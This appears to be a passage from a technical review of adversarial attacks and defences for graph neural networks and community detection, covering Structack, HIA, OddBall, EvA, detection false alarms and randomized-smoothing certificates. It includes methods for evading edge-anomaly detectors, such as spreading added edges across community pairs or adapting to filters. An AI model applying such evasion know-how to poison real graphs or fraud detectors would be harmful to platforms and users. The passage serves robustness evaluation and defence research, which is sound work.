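where Ê is the number of edges expected for a neighbourhood of N nodes. For example, suppose Ê is N^1.3. A node with nine neighbours has N = 10 and an expected 20 edges. If it has nine edges of its own and its neighbours have 11 among themselves, its score is close to 0. The table shows what happens if an attacker adds ten edges. "Inner" edges join two of the node's neighbours, and "outside" edges link the node to new neighbours in other communities that have no edges to the old ones.

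| Added edges | N | E | Expected E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 20.0 | 0.05 |
| 10 inner | 10 | 30 | 20.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 outside | 20 | 30 | 49.1 | 4.9 |
| 6 inner, 4 outside | 14 | 30 | 30.9 | 0.7 |

Inner edges make the neighbourhood more like a clique, and outside edges make it more like a star. When the attacker adds both, the effects largely cancel out. OddBall can also miss an edge within a community that joins nodes of different classes, because it doesn't use features or labels.

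Structack would be hard to detect this way. If a node with one edge gains a second edge to an unrelated node, its score under the same formula rises only from 2.2 to 2.4. Akoglu and colleagues ran OddBall on real graphs with up to 1.6 million nodes and judged that the unusual nodes it found agreed with intuition. This evaluation involved no attacker and gives no false-alarm rate.

A defender who has a partition can also count new edges between each pair of communities. Suppose there are 20 communities, which make 190 pairs, and one pair usually gains about four edges a month. If honest edges arrive independently, the probability that this pair gains 14 or more in a month is about 0.00008, which is significant at the 5% level even after correcting for 190 tests. An attacker who added ten edges between these communities would bring the month's total to at least 14 more than half the time, but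 could avoid the alarm by spreading the edges over ten pairs. Honest edges can also arrive in bursts, for example after a conference that brings two fields together, and these could trigger false alarms.

### Does the High Impact Attack escape notice?

Jeon and colleagues suggest that taking communities into account helps their High Impact Attack (HIA) evade simple detectors. They reported two measures of stealth on WIKI with 30% of edges edited, but did not run a detector.

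| Measure | Random edits | Degree rule | T-SPEAR | HIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural deviation | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Temporal violations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

They do not define either measure. The first appears to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the degree distributions before and after the attack:

Σ p(d) ln[p(d)/q(d)]

where p(d) and q(d) are the shares of nodes with degree d in the two graphs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. The second is presumably the share of edits that break the order of events in time.

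HIA's divergence is lower than T-SPEAR's but slightly higher than that of random edits. All the values are small even though each attack edited 30% of the edges, so the measure may be insensitive. A divergence of 0.014 also does not guarantee that HIA would pass the KS test on degrees. It allows a KS statistic of up to √(0.014/2), or 0.084, while a difference of 0.020 is significant on a graph the size of WIKI. For example, a drop in the share of nodes with a single edge from 30% to 23% could produce a divergence of about 0.014 and would easily fail the test. Even if HIA passed, that would reveal little about whether it evades detectors that examine single edges.

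Several of those detectors are unsuitable for WIKI, whose edges join only users to pages. Two neighbours of the same node are never joined, so every neighbourhood is a star and OddBall's edge counts cannot distinguish one from another. Similarity filters also work poorly, because a user and a page need not be alike. Lee and colleagues tested a cosine-similarity filter against T-SPEAR on Wikipedia, and its AUC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

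A likelihood filter is a more serious threat to HIA because it flags unlikely edges, and HIA adds edges that its surrogate scores in the least likely tenth of unconnected pairs. TGN's MRR of 80.5 on the clean graph is possible only if at least 80% of real test edges rank above the bottom tenth of the random alternatives. If the defender's model gave similar scores, it would rank HIA's added edges below most real ones.

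However, the defender's model trains on the edited graph, so it may learn to treat some false edges as normal. T-SHIELD's results against T-SPEAR include this effect. They are the closest available evidence because T-SPEAR, like HIA, adds edges to which a TGN surrogate assigns low probability. The results suggest that a filter might find many of the edges HIA adds on Wikipedia and far fewer on MOOC.

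T-SHIELD cannot restore the edges that HIA deletes. On WIKI, deletions alone damaged TGN almost as much as the full attack did, so a filter that removed every false edge could still leave most of the damage. HIA deletes likely edges, so the real edges that remain are less likely on average, which could make them harder to distinguish from false ones.

The evidence does not support the claim that using communities makes HIA harder to detect. Jeon and colleagues did not report the stealth measures for the version without community detection, and they do not mention communities in their rule for adding edges. A direct test would be to run T-SHIELD against both versions at the same budget and report how many added edges it caught and how many genuine edges it excluded.

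### Edits that mislead the detector

Zhu and colleagues designed attacks that edit edges to make chosen nodes look normal to an anomaly detector. They report that the attacks were effective against OddBall and against detectors based on GCNs. The edits help the attacker by changing both the surroundings of the chosen nodes and the data from which the detector learns what is normal. For OddBall, enough edits can shift the fitted relationship between N and E.

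A defender can reduce the second effect by fitting the detector to data from before the suspected attack, or by using a fitting method that gives little weight to extreme nodes. Neither helps if the edits have made the chosen nodes' surroundings normal by the old standard. In that case, the defender can combine detectors that use different information, because it is harder for an attacker to keep density, features and timing normal at once. For example, a shared word may get an edge past the Jaccard filter without making the edge likely.

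Xu and colleagues tested EDoG against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker first ran EDoG on the clean graph and then added only edges from the least suspicious quarter. With one added edge, this restriction lowered the attack's success rate from 47.5% to 7.0% on Cora and from 24.6% to 14.6% on the transaction rules. A stronger attacker could recompute EDoG's scores after each edit, since every new edge can change them.

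### False alarms

Suppose a graph has 10,000 honest edges, of which 1,000 run between communities, and an attacker adds another 20 between communities. If the defender flags every cross-community edge, 98% of the flagged edges are honest. Now suppose a better detector catches 90% of the added edges and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It finds 18 of the 20 but also flags 500 honest edges, so only 3.5% of its flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

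πt/(πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all edges that the attacker added, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest edges that it wrongly flags.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide who is most affected by the errors. Suppose 1,000 of a network's 10,000 honest edges run between communities, and a detector flags 40% of these and 1% of the edges within communities. It flags 490 honest edges, or 4.9% overall, but someone whose friendships connect two communities could have 40% of those links flagged.

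The AUCs for EDoG and T-SHIELD alone do not give t and f, but one can estimate them by assuming that the scores of honest and added edges follow normal distributions with the same spread. The table shows the results if the defender accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The result for the single added edge is for a graph the size of Cora.

| Detector and attack | AUC | Added edges per 1,000 honest ones | Added edges caught | Flags that are correct |
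|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDoG, one added edge | 0.86 | 0.2 | 46% | 0.2% |
| EDoG, Metattack | 0.73 | 50 | 22% | 18% |
| T-SHIELD, T-SPEAR on MOOC | 0.67 | 300 | 16% | 49% |
| T-SHIELD, T-SPEAR on Wikipedia | 0.86 | 300 | 46% | 74% |

The same AUC of 0.86 can mean that three-quarters of the flagged edges are correct or that almost none are, depending on how many edges the attacker adds. Tests with large budgets therefore make detection look more practical than it would be against a small local attack. Structack can add 38 edges to Cora without failing the whole-graph tests, which is a budget between these two cases. At the same AUC, a defender would find about 17 of those edges, along with roughly 250 false alarms. A stricter threshold that allowed only 17 false alarms would catch about five.

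False alarms matter less when a defender only wants to protect a classifier. Wu and colleagues' filter, for example, hardly changed accuracy on clean graphs, even if it deleted some legitimate edges. False alarms matter much more if a flag leads to a frozen account or a fraud investigation, so the defender could use the scores to decide which edges to check first, and look for evidence outside the graph before acting. For a suspicious citation, the defender can simply open the paper and check whether the reference is there.

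## How robustness evaluations treat community-guided attacks

Researchers mainly evaluate robustness by running a fixed set of published attacks, designing attacks around a particular defence, or proving that no edits within a budget can change a model's prediction. A fixed set gives direct evidence about community-guided attacks only if it contains one. Attacks designed around a defence may find the same edits without dividing the graph into communities, because they search for the most damaging edits. A proof, called a certificate, covers all edits that stay within the budget and match the kind of attack it assumes, including community-guided ones.

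### Fixed sets of attacks

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compares seven attacks in more than 450,000 training runs. The attacks are Nettack, PGD, GOttack, three other gradient-based methods (FGA, SGA and PR-BCD) and L¹D-RND, a baseline that needs little computation. None of them uses a community partition. The benchmark covers only targeted attacks on static graphs, so it could not include Structack or the High Impact Attack (HIA) in their present form.

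Each attack can make one to five edits per target, before or after training. The victims are four ordinary GNNs and nine defended ones. The graphs are Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, two low-homophily networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and a citation network of 169,343 papers. Only three of the attacks finished on the largest graph within the 120-hour limit.

For each run, the benchmark uses 50 targets that the model classifies correctly: ten with the most edges, ten with the fewest, ten with the most confident predictions, ten with the least confident, and ten chosen at random. Many earlier studies followed Nettack's selection, which ignores how many edges a node has, even though nodes with more edges are much harder to attack. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks succeeded against 88% of targets with one edge and 18% of those with 15.

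Taking degree into account lowered success rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and tuning the victim model moved them up or down by an average of 5.2 points. Both effects are several times larger than the partition's contribution to Structack on citation networks, which was at most 1.1 points of overall accuracy. If two studies choose targets or tune models differently, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a partition.

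The table shows the percentage of targets in Cora that each attack caused a model to misclassify by making one edit after training. PNA is a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, and GNNGuard is a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Attack | GCN | PNA | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 33.2 | 6.3 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 26.1 | 6.7 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
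| PGD | 29.3 | 26.8 | 6.8 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 31.7 | 8.4 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 31.6 | 8.4 |

L¹D-RND uses no gradients, labels or surrogate model. For each edit, it randomly adds or deletes an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest feature values in its surroundings.

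A GCN gives little weight to high-degree neighbours, which may explain why L¹D-RND did worst against the GCN. It came first against PNA, but its lead is small compared with the variation between runs. Structack, which prefers low-degree nodes, may be less effective against models other than the GCN.

Defences narrow the gap between simple and elaborate attacks. Against GNNGuard, the seven attacks' results differ by at most about two points, less than the three to five points by which each varies between runs. On the three homophilous graphs, L¹D-RND had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. The attacks' ranking also depends on the type of graph. On undefended models, Nettack's average rank among the seven was 1.6 on homophilous graphs and 5.5 on the Wikipedia networks, while L¹D-RND averaged 6.3 and 2.3.

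A community-guided attack therefore needs to beat L¹D-RND as well as purely random edits. One easy variant would sample new neighbours from the community with the fewest links to the target's community, but nobody seems to have tested it.

An earlier evaluation did include attacks designed around communities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Entropy-based Graph Generative Algorithms*, protected graphs in advance by adding edges inside communities. They chose the edges that most increased residual entropy, a measure of how much a partition reveals about where edges lead:

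ρ = (1/H) Σₛ [(dₛ − gₛ)/2m] log₂(2m/dₛ)

Here dₛ is the total degree of community s, gₛ is the number of edges leaving it, and H is the average number of bits needed to identify the node at the end of a random edge. For two triangles joined by one edge, ρ is 0.34. Adding a second connecting edge lowers it to 0.29.

Liu and colleagues scored how well a GCN's predictions on Cora matched the true topics, with 100 for a perfect match. DICE lowered the score from 68.1 to 41.1. With the defence, the score after DICE was 63.9, compared with 42.2 when the defender added random edges instead.

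However, the defender added edges inside the true classes, which reveals the labels the model is supposed to predict. Without any attack, the defence raised the GCN's score from 68.1 to 81.0. It raised the score of DeepWalk, a method that uses no node features, from 51.1 to 92.8. The budgets were also huge, as the attacker and the defender could each make half as many edits as the graph had edges. The test would be more realistic if the defender used Louvain communities instead of true classes.

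### Models that detect communities

In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) tested six GNNs on recovering a graph's communities. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE learned from known communities, while DiffPool, MinCut and DMoN, which maximised modularity, used no labels.

Most tests used artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, in which 10% to 50% of edges ran between communities. Goel and colleagues added noise to the features, deleted edges, and ran Nettack and Metattack. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how closely its output matched the original communities. The table shows four models' scores before and after Nettack. The scores before the attack are calculated from the reported drops.

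| Model | Strong communities (10% of edges between them) | Share lost | Weak communities (50%) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.80 → 0.53 | 34% | 0.49 → 0.28 | 43% |
| GAT | 0.77 → 0.57 | 26% | 0.44 → 0.32 | 27% |
| DiffPool | 0.55 → 0.43 | 22% | 0.43 → 0.19 | 56% |
| DMoN | 0.82 → 0.64 | 22% | 0.55 → 0.46 | 16% |

DMoN kept the highest score in both cases. Goel and colleagues suggest that it resists attacks because modularity depends on the whole network, so a few edits have little effect on it. When communities were strong, DMoN's score fell more than MinCut's (0.18 versus 0.10), but MinCut started from a lower score.

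They also conclude that strong communities protect models against every kind of perturbation. Scores after an attack were higher when communities were strong, but so were scores before it. With strong communities, the GCN and DiffPool lost a smaller share of their starting scores, GAT lost about the same share, and DMoN lost a larger one. Small differences may mean little, because the starting scores are inconsistent. For weak communities, DMoN's starting score works out at 0.55 in the Nettack test and 0.44 in the Metattack test.

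None of these attacks uses a partition. The closest is a test that deletes edges mainly at nodes with high betweenness, the measure that HIA uses to find bridge nodes. With strong communities and the heaviest deletions, DMoN's score fell from 0.80 to 0.43, compared with 0.82 to 0.44 for random deletions. This is only weak evidence that bridges are unimportant, because the heaviest setting selected 70% of the nodes, and any two selections of that size share at least 40% of the graph's nodes.

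DMoN's resilience may not extend to attacks designed to exploit communities. On some graphs, FCom-DICE hid a community from DMoN much better than ordinary DICE did.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks only because nobody designed them to get past it. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven popular defences with methods tailored to each in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), and found that most were little or no better than no defence.

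The 2026 benchmark leaves out fully adapted attacks, on the grounds that attackers and defenders usually don't know each other's methods. It includes a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, but the results differed only slightly from those of the ordinary version. That could mean that the defences are sound, or that PR-BCD's gradients are a poor guide to which edits would defeat them.

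Structack would be easy to adapt to the Jaccard filter. On Cora, it chooses 506 low-degree nodes, which give 253 × 253 = 64,009 possible pairs. If a quarter of these pairs share a word, as in the earlier estimate, the attacker can still choose the 253 edges from about 16,000 pairs. But the attacker would then need the node features as well as the edges. Adapting to a filter based on Katz similarity would need no extra information.

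*EvA* presents an attack that can adapt to almost any defence, because it needs only the defended model's output. It searches by trial and error:

1. Create 1,024 random lists of edits, each as long as the budget allows. Every edit has at least one end at a node under attack.
2. Apply each list to the graph and measure the model's accuracy.
3. Choose lists that did well and splice parts of them together to make new ones.
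4. Replace a few edits at random, aiming the new ones at nodes that the model still classifies correctly.
5. Keep the best lists and return to step 2, for 500 rounds.

This means evaluating about half a million edited graphs. A real attacker could rarely query a model that many times, but a defender can when testing their own model.

The search can also apply a per-node limit that prevents edits from raising a node's degree by more than half. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack. The budget is a share of the edges connected to the attacked nodes.

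| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA | PR-BCD with limit per node | EvA with limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 56.1 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 52.9 |

Across all its experiments, *EvA* reports an average additional drop in accuracy of about 11% over the best previous attack. The limit per node makes little difference at the smallest budget in the table, but at a 20% budget it reduces the drop in accuracy by more than 17 points.

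These budgets are percentages of the attacked nodes' edges, and only a tenth of the nodes, 281 papers, are under attack. If their degrees are typical, they have about 1,500 edges, so a 10% budget allows about 150 edits. A 10% perturbation rate as Hussain and colleagues define it would allow 798 edits on the same graph.

The limit would also affect Structack, although Structack adds only one edge to each node. Read strictly, a limit of half the original degree means that a node with one edge cannot gain another. Structack would have to skip these nodes, which it would otherwise select first, and start with those that have two edges.

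A stronger attack can also make a defence look less effective. At a budget of 10%, a GCN trained on graphs edited by PR-BCD had an accuracy of 64.1% against PR-BCD but only 49.1% against EvA.

EvA can add edges between communities when those edits work best, so a model that withstands it will probably withstand simpler community-guided edits made under the same conditions, although EvA's search can miss harmful combinations. EvA also edits the graph after training, whereas Structack and HIA edit it before.

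A community partition might even improve EvA. On large graphs, EvA divides the nodes under attack into groups and attacks one group at a time. On the citation network of 169,343 papers, this lowered accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 63.5% without the division. Communities might make good groups, since edits in one should interfere little with predictions in another. Comparing communities with random groups of the same sizes would test this.

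### Certificates

A certificate rules out every harmful set of edits within its budget, including those that a search would miss. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the first certificate for community detection. It works with any detection algorithm, and they tested it with Louvain. To certify whether two people belong to the same community, the method works as follows:

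1. Make 10,000 noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, leave every pair of nodes as it is (linked or not linked) with probability 0.7, and flip it with probability 0.3.
2. Run Louvain on each copy and count how often the two people share a community. The more common answer becomes the smoothed answer.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on the probability of that answer, with 99.9% confidence.
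4. Find the largest number of edits after which the answer must still have a probability above one half.

Suppose the lower limit is 95%, so that at most 5% of noisy copies give the other answer. An attacker now flips one pair. Copies in which that pair differs from the original graph used to have a probability of 0.3 and now have a probability of 0.7. In the worst case, all the copies that give the other answer are of this kind. Their share then rises from 5% to 5% × 0.7/0.3, or 11.7%, which leaves 88.3% for the original answer. The same calculation for more edits gives:

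| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability of the original answer | 88.3% | 72.8% | 60.3% | 53.2% | 42.7% |

The certificate therefore covers any four edits, anywhere in the graph. Jia and colleagues prove that no method using this noise can guarantee more without further assumptions about the detection algorithm. Even if all 10,000 copies gave the same answer, the certificate would cover only 14 edits. It also covers only whether the chosen people are in the same community, and how to get a full partition from the smoothed answers is still an open question.

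The guarantee covers only the pairs of nodes to which the noise applies. One of the test graphs has 1,005 people and 25,571 email links. Applying the noise to every pair would add about 144,000 links to each noisy copy and obscure the communities. But in the experiments, the attacker could edit only edges among 100 randomly chosen nodes, so the noise had to cover only 4,950 pairs. A guarantee limited in this way does not apply to Structack, which picks its nodes from the whole graph.

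Some certificates for node classifiers use noise better suited to sparse graphs. In one certificate that *EvA* attacks, the noise adds each missing edge with probability 0.001 and deletes each existing edge with probability 0.4. On Cora-ML, this adds about 3,900 edges and deletes about 3,200, so the graph keeps roughly the same number of edges.

The drawback is that edge additions become much harder to certify than deletions. A given missing edge appears in one noisy copy in a thousand, but in 60% of copies if an attacker adds it. By the same worst-case calculation, the model must give the same answer in more than 99.9% of copies to certify one addition, compared with about 80% for one deletion. The certificate in that experiment covers three deletions and no additions, so it does not apply to an attack that adds edges between communities.

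EvA made such certificates less useful. With a budget of 5%, it lowered the share of nodes with a correct and certified prediction below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack. The certificates still held, because a certificate guarantees only that predictions are stable around the graph it starts from, and an attacker may already have edited that graph.

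These certificates for classifiers also assume the weights are fixed, so they do not cover poisoning attacks such as Structack and HIA. In principle, smoothing could be extended to cover training, but the defender would have to retrain the model on thousands of noisy copies of the graph.

### Budgets per node and per community

Limiting the number of edits at each node can let a certificate cover more cases. Suppose a certificate for a trained model, computed without noise, guarantees that a node's prediction stays the same under any four edits. Without such a limit, an attacker with 253 edits could place five at that node, and the certificate would not guarantee its prediction.

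Suppose each node can gain or lose only one edge. If a node has three neighbours and the model takes plain averages in two layers, only edits at the node itself or at those neighbours can affect its prediction. There are at most four such edits, so the certificate covers the node however many edits the attacker makes elsewhere. In a GCN, some edits further away also matter because they change the degrees that determine the weights.

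A budget per community would suit an attacker who controls accounts in only one community. With smoothing, the defender could add noise only to node pairs inside that community. The certificate might then cover any four edits there but would not cover even one added edge to another community, a change that community-guided attacks often make. To cover both, the defender must add noise to both kinds of pairs, perhaps at different rates. As with tests on separate communities, the partition would have to predate the attack. No published certificate seems to use such budgets.

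A larger certificate is not always better because, as Jia and colleagues point out, enough edits can change the true communities, and the detected communities should then change too. This problem is the counterpart of over-robustness in node classifiers.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A researcher can measure how much a community partition helps an attack by running the same attack with and without it. Both versions should edit the same nodes and make the same numbers of additions and deletions, so that they differ only in how they pair nodes. A shuffled partition, which keeps the community sizes but assigns members at random, would be a useful further control. Any benefit it brings comes from how the attack spreads its edits rather than from real communities.

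Both versions also need the same limit per node and the same budget, stated as a number of edits as well as a rate. They should have the same knowledge, including access to any surrogate model. If the attacker sees only edges, the comparison should include other rules that need only edges, such as linking low-degree nodes at random or by Katz similarity.

The test needs enough runs to detect a small effect. EvA's results on Cora-ML typically vary by about two percentage points between data splits, so a researcher would need about 63 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% level. Using the same splits for both versions would reduce this number. The runs should also include several Louvain partitions.

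The researcher should choose a detector and its false-alarm rate before running the attacks. One option is a likelihood filter that flags 5% of genuine edges. The results should include the share of added edges that the detector catches and the model's accuracy after the defender removes every flagged edge. Both versions of the attack, with and without the community partition, should then be allowed to adapt to the detector. Using the partition might lower accuracy by two more points before filtering but also make the added edges easier to detect, in which case the attacker could do better without it.
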